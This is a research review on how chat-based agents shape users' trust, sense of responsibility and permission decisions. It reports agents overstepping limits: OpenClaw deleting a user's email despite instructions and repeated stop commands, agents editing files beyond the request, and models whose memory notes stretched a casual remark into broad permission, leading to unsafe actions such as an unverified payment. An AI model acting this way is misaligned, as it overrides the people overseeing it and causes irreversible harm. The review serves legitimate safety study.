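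The language-model group and the dashboard users both switched to the AI's answer in 57 percent of disagreements, but the language-model group seems to have done so at the wrong times. This finding is less secure than the percentages suggest, because an AI that is right 70 percent of the time gives about three wrong answers in ten, which left each person very few chances to defend a correct judgement. He and colleagues also added the language-model group as a follow-up that was not in their preregistered plan. The groups did not differ significantly in final accuracy.

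The detailed results hardly support the claim in the paper's abstract that the chat led to higher trust. Trust did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the chats, and the language-model group's ratings were, if anything, slightly lower than those of the other groups with explanations. People accepted more of the AI's mistakes without saying that they trusted it more.

*PaperTrail* (2026) found a similar split between trust and behavior among 26 people who did a writing task with help from a language model. Showing the model's claims beside the evidence for them lowered people's trust in the model, but they relied on it about as much as before. Users' stated trust in an agent is therefore a poor measure of what they will approve.

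The language-model group also took longer than any other, averaging 62 minutes for the whole study compared with 34 for the dashboard group. Yet it was worse than the other groups with explanations at naming the facts behind the AI's predictions. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people feel they understand something much better than they do. An agent could create the same illusion. A user who is unsure about the `old-exports` folder might ask whether it is safe to delete and get a confident paragraph about redundant copies. If the model has seen only the folder's name and size, that paragraph is a guess, but the user may feel that they have checked.

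### More useful, but no more convincing

*Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) found a limit to the appeal of chat. Twenty people, mostly computer science students, answered questions about a simulated factory. Each used a professional dashboard for some questions and a chatbot that used GPT-4o for others.

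Twelve people rated the chatbot as more useful, and two preferred the dashboard. On confidence, eight favored each interface and four were undecided. The researchers then asked which interface participants would choose in various situations. Fifteen chose the chatbot and three the dashboard for situations where speed mattered. When confidence mattered, 18 chose the dashboard, two said both, and nobody chose the chatbot alone.

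In interviews, participants said they wanted to see the figures behind an answer, and one said that "having access to the raw data" gave them more confidence. Some tested the chatbot by repeating a question to see whether the answer changed. The participants were technically trained and had just used both the chatbot and the dashboard. That comparison, which people who only use an agent through a chat can't make, may have drawn their attention to what the chatbot left out.

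A larger follow-up, *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), avoids this problem because each of its 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries used only one interface. Those with the chatbot found the work less demanding, especially on the easiest task, which they finished in 81 seconds on average, compared with 118 for those with the dashboard. The advantage shrank as the tasks got harder. On the hardest one, accuracy was 47 percent with the chatbot and 50 percent with the dashboard, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

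After each task, the managers rated how likely they would be to act or make a decision based solely on information from the interface. The ratings did not differ detectably between the two groups. Chat users were more willing than the other group to rely on the information only when they could first verify it with another tool. Finding the work easier did not make people feel ready to act without checking. But the ratings record only what people said they would do, and the loan experiment showed that people can rely too heavily on a system without reporting any unusual trust in it.

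The studies probably disagree partly because they compared chat with different alternatives. Hildebrand and Bergner compared it with a form that showed people nothing extra. The factory dashboards displayed the underlying data, which people could no longer see when they moved to a chat. When an agent requests permission to delete a folder, a list of the files inside, with their sizes and dates, would be the equivalent of the dashboard. A bare dialog with an `rm` command in it is closer to the form. Replacing that dialog with a chat might well raise trust, while replacing the list of files might not. People in 2026 have also had more experience of chatbots' mistakes than the investors had in 2020.

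### Which steps people hand over

In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) came closer to how people use agents by testing one that could act, not just advise. They built a tool for managing a website's posts and users, which people could operate by hand or through a chat agent whose tool calls actually created, changed and deleted records. Of the 73 students who took part, 23 worked by hand, 25 could choose between the two, and 25 were told to use the agent as much as possible.

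The students with access to the agent did not avoid using it for deletions. They sent it an average of 0.39 messages per deletion task, the same as for tasks that only involved reading. The average was 0.35 for creating records and 0.25 for editing them. None of these differences was statistically significant.

Dizon and colleagues call this result inconclusive, because the number of messages doesn't show how carefully people wrote them or checked the outcome. The students also had little to fear, because the task list told them what to delete and the records were not their own. The study did not measure trust or perceived risk, so it can't show whether deleting felt safer through the agent or equally harmless either way.

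Dizon and colleagues conclude that the agent took over the operations but not the reading. People told to prefer the agent made 5.7 clicks on average, compared with 10.0 for those working by hand. They scrolled 8.4 times, compared with 10.5, but this difference was not significant. The tool encouraged people to look at the results by opening the relevant page after each successful action. This helps when the user can reverse an edit, but a permanent deletion has already happened by the time the user sees the page.

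The averages also don't show how much people varied in how often they used the agent. Stable differences between individuals accounted for roughly half of that variation, and some people rarely used the agent even when told to prefer it. If chat does make people less cautious, it may do so mainly for the minority who hand nearly everything over to the agent.

### Why approving an action is a different test

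Recent research on agents does not seem to include an experiment that shows some people a permission request in a chat and others the same request in a separate dialog. The closest studies vary other things. Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers between four approval screens that differed in the information they showed and how they organised it. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) compared two designs of consent prompt for agents' tool calls. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) did measure how risky people felt a decision was, but all its participants got financial advice from a chatbot, and only the chatbot's human-likeness varied.

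Any claim that chat makes people approve more dangerous actions is therefore an inference from research on advice, though a reasonable one in some respects. Accepting a recommended portfolio is a yes-or-no response to a machine's proposal, much like answering an approval prompt. An investor who accepts the wrong portfolio after a pleasant chat makes roughly the same mistake as a user who approves the wrong deletion. The loan experiment also showed that people can abandon a correct judgement in conversation with a language model.

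But the people in the loan experiment had studied each application and reached their own decision before the AI gave its advice. Many users haven't formed a judgement of their own. A user who sees an `rm` command in the middle of a task may have no opinion about the folder and may not remember what is in it, so the danger is that they never doubt the command.

The house hunters' sensible behaviour may not carry over to people using agents either. The house hunters' trust responded to accuracy, but their system was wrong every time, and they could compare each house with a short list of requirements. An agent's users seldom see a bad request, so they get little practice at noticing one, and they have no such list to check it against.

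Trust in an adviser also differs from perceived risk. Someone may believe that an agent is competent and well-meaning and still hesitate to let it handle 15 years of photographs that have no backup. None of the experiments that compared chat with a graphical interface asked people how likely harm was or how bad it would be. The investors who put more coins into the portfolio may have thought it was safer, or may just have enjoyed the chat.

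Existing figures on approval prompts don't show whether people trust a system more when they reach it through a chat. In Anthropic's study, paid testers let most dangerous commands through, but the prompts they judged came from an agent that people direct in ordinary language. Conversation may therefore have affected their error rate, and without a comparison group there is no way to tell how much.

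A proper test would also have to separate the effect of the earlier conversation from the effect of the approval request's format. In the investment experiments, the conversation came before the recommendation and may have already gained people's trust. Researchers could have some people set up a task by chatting and others by filling in a form, then show half of each group the approval request as a chat message and the other half as a system dialog. If the earlier conversation is what makes people careless, moving the approval request out of the chat would not protect them.

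## Why would a conversation make an action feel less risky?

A user might approve a deletion more readily in a chat because the agent seems like a considerate person. The user might also see the deletion as the agent's action and not feel fully responsible for it. Or the agent's explanation might be so fluent that it seems to come from an expert. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, making the agent less friendly would do little for a user who feels that the agent will take the blame.

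### Human-likeness as a source of trust

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves proposed that people treat computers as social actors. According to *When do robo-advisors make us better investors?* (Back, Morana and Spann, 2023), this means people apply social habits such as politeness to technology, even when they know it is a machine and have used it for years. If those habits include trust, an agent that takes turns and apologises for its mistakes might get some of the goodwill people show a helpful colleague.

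Few experiments connect human-likeness with perceived risk itself. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, 1,256 people, over 90 percent of them American, asked a chatbot how to invest their savings and received a specific recommendation. The researchers randomly varied the chatbot's picture (a computer or a person), name (a code or "David") and writing style (procedural, or friendly with small talk). Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how human the chatbot seemed, how competent it seemed (cognitive trust), how much warmth and goodwill they felt from it (affective trust), and how risky it would be to follow the recommendation.

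The researchers then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the link between human-likeness and perceived risk runs through each of the two kinds of trust. Participants who rated the chatbot one point more human gave it 0.218 points more cognitive trust, and each additional point of cognitive trust went with a risk rating 0.359 points lower. Multiplying these two coefficients gives the link through cognitive trust, a reduction of about 0.078 points in perceived risk for each additional point of human-likeness. The table shows the same calculation for the paper's other coefficients.

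| Route from human-likeness to perceived risk | First step | Second step | Change in perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through cognitive trust | +0.218 | −0.359 | −0.078 |
| Through affective trust | +0.401 | +0.105 | +0.042 |
| Direct link | | | +0.120 |
| Total | | | +0.084 |

The total is positive, so people who found the chatbot more human considered its recommendation slightly riskier. According to the paper's abstract, human-likeness reduces perceived risk through both kinds of trust, but in these results only cognitive trust (believing the chatbot is competent) went with lower risk. When a second analysis estimated all the paths together, cognitive trust was still linked to lower risk, but affective trust (feeling warmly towards the chatbot) had no detectable effect, and human-likeness had no detectable direct effect.

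The researchers suggest that almost-human writing may unsettle people, or that an emotional tone in financial advice may sound like a sales pitch. They proposed these explanations after seeing the results, but human features have raised perceived risk before. In an experiment by Kim and McGill, which the paper cites, gambling machines with human features seemed riskier to people who felt they had little power and less risky to those who felt powerful.

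Participants also rated their own knowledge of finance. Among those with little knowledge, each point of human-likeness lowered perceived risk by 0.093 points through cognitive trust, compared with 0.060 among the more knowledgeable. The direct link between human-likeness and higher perceived risk was indistinguishable from zero for novices and was 0.161 for the more knowledgeable, although this difference was significant in only some versions of the analysis. If human-likeness reassures anyone, it is probably people who know little about the subject. However, self-ratings may reflect confidence as much as expertise.

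### What the mediation analysis cannot prove

The figures in the table would be the same if the causes ran in a different order. Someone who liked the recommendation might conclude that the chatbot is competent, or someone generally comfortable with technology might rate it highly for both humanity and competence. Participants gave all their ratings in one session after the conversation, and the researchers say their results show which perceptions go together, not which one causes another.

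Only the chatbot's design was randomly assigned, and it did not significantly change either kind of trust. This is weak evidence against the theory because the designs hardly differed in how human they seemed. Writing style had the largest effect, raising perceived human-likeness by just 0.29 points. Even if the entire route through cognitive trust were causal, that increase would raise cognitive trust by only about 0.06 points, which a study of this size could easily miss. It would lower perceived risk by about 0.02 points on a seven-point scale. The mechanism could therefore be real and still make almost no difference when a developer gives an agent a friendlier style.

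### Humanlike chatbots that gained no extra trust

In *Simulating the Effects of Social Presence on Trust, Privacy Concerns*, Ng, Coopamootoo and colleagues (2020) gave 410 people in the UK a written description of a banking chatbot. Some read about XRO23, which was purely functional, and others read about Emma, which could use the customer's preferred name, respond to their feelings and offer encouragement. Both descriptions promised security and accuracy. Participants expected Emma to feel much more like human company, but they did not trust it detectably more or worry detectably less about privacy.

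Yet across all the participants, those who sensed more of a human presence also trusted the chatbot more, and the investment experiment produced the same pattern. A more companionable design did not detectably increase trust in either study, so the correlation may reflect differences between people more than any effect of the design.

When Ng and colleagues asked about particular actions, the answers were inconsistent. Participants were less willing to give their account number to Emma than to XRO23, but more comfortable linking their whole bank account to Emma. They preferred XRO23 for reporting a lost card. The reluctance to share account numbers was statistically strong. Only three of the twelve questions about automating tasks showed a difference, none by a wide margin, so some of those differences may be due to chance. Participants didn't use either chatbot, and people may behave differently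 in a real conversation.

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States chat with a language model for a few minutes about everyday subjects. The most humanlike version had a name and a human emoji, wrote informally, varied its response speed and expressed empathy. The least humanlike version had a robot emoji and kept to the facts.

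People rated the most humanlike version 0.39 points more human on a five-point scale and sent it more messages, but they did not trust it more. In a game with real payoffs, participants chose how many of 100 points to entrust to the AI, and the averages for the two versions were almost identical. The study was large enough to rule out an average difference of more than a fifth of a standard deviation, which researchers conventionally consider a small effect.

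The averages may hide differences between countries. Brazilian participants reported more trust in humanlike versions, while Japanese participants reported less trust in a version that had a human name and an informal style but little warmth. Only about 100 people in each country used each version, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues treat these results as exploratory.

The paper suggests that trust stayed the same because the humanlike design did not change how competent or intelligent people thought the chatbot was. This fits the investment experiment, in which only judgements of competence were associated with lower perceived risk. A friendly manner may not make actions feel safer because it doesn't make the system seem more capable. But a few minutes' chat about food is a limited test. Someone who has watched an agent work for an hour has a much better basis for judging its competence,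 and that judgement may be correct.

Removing an agent's name and emojis might not make it seem like a machine. In an earlier study by the same team, 1,100 people in ten countries explained what had made a chatbot seem human or not. About a third mentioned the flow of the conversation, a quarter mentioned the chatbot's grasp of their perspective, and fewer than one in 200 mentioned consciousness. Any agent that replies sensibly in a chat has the first two qualities to some degree, even if its style is plain.

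### A humanlike adviser that people consulted less

Human-likeness can also discourage people from using a system. Back and colleagues had 407 people trade imaginary assets for real money, with advice from a program. In one part of the experiment, participants got advice only if they asked for it. One group could type questions to "Charles", which had a picture and replied in ordinary language, while the other could click a button marked "Recommendation". Both got the same advice. On average, people asked Charles for advice 3.14 times and clicked the button 5.51 times. In the Charles group, 29.5 percent never asked for advice, compared with 12.5 percent in the button group.

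The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the adviser. Back and colleagues think that asking a humanlike adviser for help may feel like admitting dependence. A simpler explanation is that typing takes more effort than clicking. Back and colleagues reply that people sent Charles about as many messages, including small talk, as the other group made clicks. That weakens the objection, but someone who enjoys small talk may still tire of typing the same request every round.

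This result, unlike Hildebrand and Bergner's, is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply do what a friendly machine suggests. If people are reluctant to ask a humanlike adviser for help, they may also be reluctant to ask an agent whether a command is safe. A sociable agent could then lead people to check less even if they don't trust it more.

### Feeling that someone else did it

Psychologists use the term "sense of agency" for the experience of controlling one's actions and their results. The term has nothing to do with AI agents. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) distinguishes an immediate feeling of having done something from an explicit judgement that one did it. Researchers can study the judgement by asking people directly. To study the feeling, they often use the fact that a deliberate action and its result seem closer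 together in time than they really are.

*Empirical Evidence for a Diminished Sense of Agency in Speech Interfaces* (Limerick, Moore and Coyle, 2015) compares people's sense of agency when they speak a command and when they press a key. Participants watched a clock hand that went round every 2.56 seconds. They pressed Enter or said "Go", heard a tone half a second later, and reported where the hand had been at the moment of the action or the tone. A shorter perceived interval between the two would suggest a stronger sense of agency.

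Researchers concluded that people feel less in control when they use their voice than when they press a key, but the figures are not convincing. In the first experiment, with 14 people, the interval between the action and its result seemed 45.56 milliseconds shorter than it was with the key and 45.90 milliseconds shorter with the voice. The shortening was statistically significant only for the key, because the voice results varied more from person to person. That doesn't show that the two differ, and their averages were practically equal.

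The first experiment also had a timing problem. Participants judged that their spoken action happened at the start of the word, but the computer timed the tone from the end of the word, so the tone came later than intended. Limerick and colleagues corrected this in a second experiment and analysed data from 13 people. The interval now seemed 94 milliseconds shorter when participants pressed a key and 10 milliseconds longer when they spoke. The gap is large and in the expected direction, but people varied so much that neither figure differed significantly from zero.

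The timing measure may also be a poor guide to how people feel when they work with a machine. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* reports that the measure tracked the sense of agency when two people performed a task together, but not when one partner was a computer. And saying "Go" to produce a tone is much simpler than having a conversation.

Handing over the work may not weaken the sense of agency. The 2014 review cites research in which control over individual movements did not affect people's sense of agency when they controlled the goal. Someone who tells an agent to free up disk space has chosen the goal, and may feel as much in charge as someone who drags files to a bin. But the person using the agent did not choose to delete `old-exports` in particular, and may not feel that they did.

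### Cheating by dial

An experiment on cheating gives stronger evidence that people use machines to distance themselves from what they do. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked 597 people to report ten die rolls and paid them one cent per point reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some people reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report them, and instructed it by writing a rule for each number, choosing example data to train it, or setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

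| How people reported their rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | About 95% |
| Gave the machine explicit rules | About 75% |
| Chose example data | About 50% |
| Set a goal on a dial | About 15% |

A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results. Köbis and colleagues explain that people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest. Writing the rule "if the roll is 1, report 6" means spelling out the lie, while turning a dial towards profit can earn the same money without stating what the machine should do.

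People asked for cheating far less often in ordinary language than with the dial, even though ordinary language is often vague. When Köbis and colleagues asked 390 other people to write their instructions in ordinary language, only about 25 percent said they had requested any cheating, which was close to the rate for explicit rules. Independent readers judged that 40 percent of the instructions asked for cheating, still less than half the rate for the dial. People also asked for no more cheating from machines than from human assistants.

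People were therefore most dishonest when they used a graphical control, not when they wrote instructions. The comparison is imperfect because the people who wrote instructions also reported some rolls themselves, which may have made them think about honesty. But it suggests that people escape responsibility by leaving the method open, whatever the interface. Both a typed request such as "free up some disk space" and a button marked "Clean up" leave it open.

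Users can feel less responsible for an action without judging it less dangerous. The people who turned the dial towards profit had nothing to lose, and the experiment did not measure perceived risk. A user may think a deletion is dangerous and approve it anyway because the agent proposed it and the agent's maker will get the blame. Another user may feel fully responsible for the same deletion and believe it is safe.

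If chat mainly weakens users' sense of responsibility, it should do the most damage when other people bear the harm, such as when an agent emails customers or deletes a shared database. It should matter less on a personal laptop, because the owners lose their own photographs no matter who was responsible. If chat instead makes actions seem less dangerous, people would be careless with their own files as well.

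### Prose that sounds competent

In psychology, fluency is the ease with which people take something in. People may treat a fluent explanation as a sign that its author knows the subject. This is often reasonable when the author is human, because people find it hard to speak smoothly and in detail about something they don't understand. A language model can generate equally smooth prose whether or not it has the relevant facts, so its fluency is a much weaker sign of knowledge.

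This explanation has an advantage over the one based on human-likeness because it works through perceived competence, the only kind of trust associated with lower perceived risk in the investment experiment. It might also help explain why people in the loan experiment abandoned correct answers and deferred to a language model, though being able to ask it anything may also have contributed.

The experiments on humanlike design don't settle whether fluent prose makes an action feel less risky. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues varied their chatbot's warmth but used the same language model for every version, so the most factual version was presumably as easy to read as the friendliest. A direct test would give people the same facts about a deletion in smooth and in awkward prose, then ask how likely the deletion was to cause harm.

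Some people may knowingly accept errors in return for convenience. The survey in *Personality over Precision* asked 173 Americans whether they would prefer ChatGPT to Google because it was easier to use, "despite incorrect or misleading information". People who used both every day tended to agree (an average of 3.54 on a five-point scale), while those who used Google daily but ChatGPT less often tended to disagree (2.38). The answers were similar when the reason given was that ChatGPT was humanlike or conversational.

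Someone who makes this trade isn't necessarily underestimating the risk, and would learn nothing new from a reminder that the system makes mistakes. But the daily users of both also gave ChatGPT 4.30 out of 5 for trustworthiness, so they may think its errors are rare. The question also combined a preference with its drawback, so people who liked ChatGPT might have agreed without thinking much about the drawback. Accepting a wrong answer to a search is also less serious than accepting a wrong deletion.

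### Changing the agent's tone

If an agent's manner misleads people, its developer could make it more formal or have it express doubt. The purpose would be to help people match their trust to the agent's reliability, not to make them trust it less in every case.

Making an agent less humanlike, such as by removing emojis and empathy, probably wouldn't reduce justified trust much or make users much more cautious. In the experiment across six countries, people trusted the plainest chatbot as much on average as the friendliest. The experiment didn't vary the quality of the chatbot's answers, so it can't show whether a plain style helps people tell good answers from bad ones.

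Letting users choose a chatbot's tone may make their trust in it less well calibrated. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 60 people could use sliders to adjust eight aspects of a chatbot's personality while discussing subjects such as work stress or a nightmare. They found the chatbot more humanlike and reported greater trust in it. But the sliders changed instructions about its manner, not the underlying model, so there is little reason to think it had become more reliable. Controlling the chatbot may itself have reassured them.

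Expressions of doubt can improve calibration, but only if they accompany the claims that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose an agent makes 100 claims that a deletion is safe, 90 of them right and 10 wrong, and a user accepts every confident claim and rejects every hedged one.

| Where the agent hedges | Wrong claims rejected | Right claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 |
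| On a random half of its claims | 5 of 10 | 45 of 90 |
| Mostly where it is wrong | 8 of 10 | 9 of 90 |

The last column shows the justified trust lost. Hedging half the claims at random makes users reject half of the right ones along with half of the wrong ones. Hedges that follow the agent's actual errors prevent more harm and lose a fifth as much justified trust. If the agent hedged every claim, users would either reject everything or, more likely, learn to ignore the hedges.

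*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* recommends that a financial adviser briefly explain the data behind each recommendation and how uncertain it is, and use friendly language only alongside that evidence. The paper did not test this design. It also notes that signs of competence may lower perceived risk and could help persuade people to act. An agent that shows these signs without being competent could therefore lead people to underestimate the risk of an action.

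An agent that deletes files may help users more by saying what it has examined than by expressing general doubt. "I have looked only at this folder's name and size" gives the user a specific reason to open the folder, which "this should be safe to delete" does not. The harness could produce the more specific message from its record of tool calls, so the model would not have to judge its own certainty.

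## What do users think their own words have authorised?

Users set limits as well as assign tasks in a chat. Someone who asks an agent to free up disk space might add "check with me before you delete anything" and then leave it to work unattended. Like any instruction in a request, this only influences what the model attempts, even though it sounds like a condition the agent has to meet.

### Instructions and enforced permissions

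Telling the model to check first makes it less likely to delete something without warning, but no program compares its tool calls with that instruction before they run.

A permission rule takes effect after the model generates a tool call. For example, a user of Claude Code can forbid commands that start with `rm`, and the harness then blocks every matching command, whatever the conversation contains.

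The instruction "Don't delete anything" covers every way of removing a file, although the model may not follow it. A rule against `rm` always blocks the commands it matches, but Anthropic warns that it can miss commands that call the same program in another form. For a firmer limit, Anthropic recommends a sandbox, which restricts what an agent can reach regardless of how its commands are written.

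Users can easily confuse instructions and permissions because they give both in the same window. In Claude Code, users can add a comment when they answer yes or no to an approval prompt, so one answer may contain both a permission and an instruction. The table is based on Anthropic's documentation, but the comments in it are invented.

| What the user does | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|
| Types "ask me before deleting anything" | Sends the sentence to the model |
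| Answers yes | Runs this one command |
| Answers yes and adds "but keep the photos" | Runs the command, then sends the comment to the model |
| Answers "Yes, and don't ask again" for `npm test` | Runs the command and saves a rule for future sessions in the same project |
| Answers no | Blocks the command and stops the agent's turn |
| Answers no and adds a reason | Blocks the command, sends the reason to the model, and lets the agent continue |

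If a user approves a deletion with "yes, but keep the photos", Claude Code runs the deletion unchanged, and the photos may already be gone by the time the model receives the condition. A colleague would listen to the whole sentence before acting. Few people would guess that the agent stops if they refuse without giving a reason, but can try something else if they give one.

Questions from the agent can be confusing in the same way. The model may write "Shall I delete these?" in the chat, or the harness may show an approval prompt. The model's question appears only if the model happens to generate it, while the harness shows its prompt whenever the settings require one. If the user replies "no need to ask", the model may stop asking, but the reply doesn't change the harness's settings.

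This matters most when the harness doesn't prompt for approval. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can direct from a messaging app, runs commands on its host computer without approval prompts by default. Its documentation from May 2026 describes this as a deliberate choice for a personal assistant with one trusted user. It also describes guardrails in the model's standing instructions as "soft guidance only". With those settings, a question from the model may be the user's only check before a command runs.

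With automatic review, a user's words can affect which actions run. According to Anthropic, a second model in Claude Code's auto mode can block actions that go beyond the user's request. But this depends on the model interpreting the request correctly.

### "Confirm before acting"

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked the OpenClaw agent to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". By her account, which Willison (2026) reproduces, this had worked well on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent started deleting messages.

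Yue posted a screenshot of the chat. Over three minutes she asked the agent what it was doing, then wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including one it labelled a "nuclear option", which would trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported that the agent deleted her entire inbox, although the commands in the screenshot targeted older messages.

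Yue blamed compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so when a session grows too long, the software condenses the earlier part into a summary. Her inbox was large enough to trigger this, and she said her instruction got lost in the process. The message presumably stayed in her chat history, where it would have looked as if it still applied.

An enforced permission doesn't disappear when a conversation gets long, as an instruction can. If the agent had been able to read mail but not delete it, losing the instruction would have done no harm. Yan (2026) cites the incident to make the same distinction in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, and adds that a user who intervenes after an agent has started may be too late.

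Yue's later messages were too recent for compaction to explain why they failed. Perhaps the software held them until the agent finished what it was doing. Earlier versions of Claude Code, for instance, didn't let users change the agent's permission rules until its turn ended. A user who types "stop" may expect the agent to halt immediately, but the message may have to wait in a queue.

The case is rare evidence of what a user believed. Yue called it a "rookie mistake", which Goldman presents as an admission of overconfidence. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that she had come to trust OpenClaw with small tasks after weeks of success on the test inbox. Her trust seems to have come more from that experience than from the friendliness of the chat. But those tests could show only that the model followed her instruction when there was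 little email to read.

The agent later apologised, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. It also promised, "It won't happen again", but that promise does no more to prevent a deletion than the original instruction did.

Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, asks what hope other people have if a specialist like Yue can make this mistake. Her expertise may not have helped much, because nothing in the chat would have shown her that the instruction was gone.

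### How practitioners judge a request

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked people who work with agents how they decide what to permit. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then turned the recurring answers into a survey that 115 others completed. Of these, 107 answered the questions about permissions.

In the survey, 73.0 percent said they fully understood how their agents behaved, 24.3 percent said they partly did, and 0.9 percent said they did not. The interviewees were less confident, and almost half described their understanding as partial or absent. They mostly understood what they could see, such as changed files, logs and the agent's account of its reasoning, which one interviewee called "only observable things". They were less sure how the agent decided when to ask permission, or what happened to their data.

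Survey respondents also learned about agents by checking their work: 73.9 percent reviewed the changes by hand, 67.0 percent read the reasoning or logs, and 39.1 percent used another tool or agent. Even so, 62.6 percent sometimes doubted that an agent was doing what it claimed, so at least 41 of the 115 must have had these doubts while also claiming full understanding. The two answers can be consistent, because someone can fully understand finished code without believing the agent's account of how it wrote it.

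Respondents judged permission requests mainly by how far the action reached, how much damage it could do, and whether it fitted the task.

| Type of request or situation | Response | Share of 107 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More likely to grant | 98.1% |
| Controlled or isolated environment | More likely to grant | 82.2% |
| Clearly limited scope | More likely to grant | 81.3% |
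| Deleting files | Less likely to grant | 69.2% |
| Action that doesn't fit the task | Less likely to grant | 67.3% |
| Access to sensitive data | Would never grant | 61.7% |
| Access to email or other personal information | Would never grant | 58.9% |
| Administrator (root) access | Would never grant | 56.1% |
| Deleting files | Would never grant | 23.4% |

Salerno and colleagues conclude that people also consider whether they could undo an action. Their evidence comes mainly from the interviews. One participant was wary of deletion requests, preferred to do any justified deletion personally, and relied on backups and version control to recover from mistakes.

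These criteria are sensible, and they suggest that experienced users don't approve whatever a polite agent proposes. But the survey recorded what people said they would do, and only 47.7 percent said they read permission requests carefully, while 33.6 percent said they skimmed them and 20.6 percent said they approved by default. Salerno and colleagues recruited volunteers through their own contacts and online communities, so the sample may lean towards people with strong opinions about agents.

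The limits a user has in mind may also differ from those the software enforces. Nearly everyone in Salerno and colleagues' study was more willing to allow reading, yet most would never let an agent see sensitive data. Claude Code normally runs some read-only commands without a permission prompt, including `cat`, which displays a file's contents. A user who would "never" share passwords may therefore make them available by starting the agent in a project folder that contains them, unless a rule or another safeguard prevents it. The study did not compare people's answers with their settings, so it's unclear how many had set a rule to block the access they would "never" allow.

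Permission can also cover more than the user meant. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another found that an agent with full permission sometimes created extra files and edited a project's introductory document. These agents may have stayed within their permissions, but the users had relied on their requests to set a narrower limit, as they might with a colleague who had the same access.

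Refusals caused a similar misunderstanding. An interviewee using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, turned down several of its requests for permission. The agent then stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee felt that it had found a way around the refusals. Salerno and colleagues point out that it may have found another permitted method. A person who refuses to let an agent open a password file may mean only that file, or may want the agent to abandon any plan that needs the password, but refusing blocks only the single action in either case.

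### Casual remarks that last

Some agents have persistent memory: they write notes in one session and receive them again in later ones. This saves users from repeating, for example, that they like short answers, but it also means a remark about one task can affect later tasks. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an agent records an impatient remark.

Liang and colleagues gave language models 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. The first time a model asked for confirmation, a scripted user objected with a phrase such as "you don't need to keep asking me". The model finished the chore and wrote a note for itself. In a new session, it received that note along with an unrelated, far more serious task. Another model rated the stakes of the chores at a median of 2 out of 10 and those of the later tasks at 9.

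In 200 of the later scenarios, the user requested an action, but a model that looked into the situation would have found a reason to ask before going ahead. Taking the action without asking counted as unsafe. The table gives the results for two Anthropic models.

| Model | No memory | With its own note, everyday tasks | With its own note, coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Under 1% | 79% | 81% |
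| Claude Opus 4.7 | Under 1% | 58% | 49% |

The models wrote all their notes during coding tasks, but the effect was about as strong in everyday situations. In one example, a user waived confirmation during a clean-up, and the agent later sent a $1.2 million payment run to an account that nobody had verified. The notes also led models to skip safety checks that needed no input from the user. With those scenarios included, the unsafe-action rate with notes was 66 to 81 percent for Sonnet 4.6 and 35 to 58 percent for Opus 4.7.

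Part of the problem was how the models worded their notes. One model wrote that the user "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". Liang and colleagues graded the scope of 599 notes on a five-level scale, from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions that affect other people. Of these notes, 93.0 percent were broader than the original instruction, by about two levels on average.

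Better wording would not solve the whole problem, because the same models still acted unsafely in 10 to 60 percent of cases, depending on the model and the type of task, when they received the full transcript of the earlier session instead of a note. The breadth of a note also did not consistently predict how dangerous it was, so a user who read an agent's memory could easily miss the dangerous notes.

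The user's remark "you should prioritize speed here" didn't mention permission, but most models' notes turned it into a lasting goal, and only 32 of 575 notes tied it to the task at hand. Notes of this kind raised Sonnet 4.6's unsafe-action rate to 51–57 percent in the scenarios where it should have asked the user.

The percentages don't estimate how often agents with memory cause harm in practice, because Liang and colleagues built every later task around a hidden problem and supplied the memory note automatically each time. An approval prompt enforced by the harness could also have stopped a payment, whatever the note contained.

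No real users took part, so the experiment can't show what people expect when they make such remarks. "You don't need to keep asking me" could plausibly mean from now on, but someone who says it about old to-do files is very unlikely to be thinking of a million-dollar payment. Human listeners usually infer such limits from the situation, so speakers seldom state them.

Clicks can become lasting permissions in a similar way. Some proposed systems learn from a user's past approvals which requests to grant automatically. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a settled preference, because people told the researchers that they often approved requests out of habit, tiredness or hurry.

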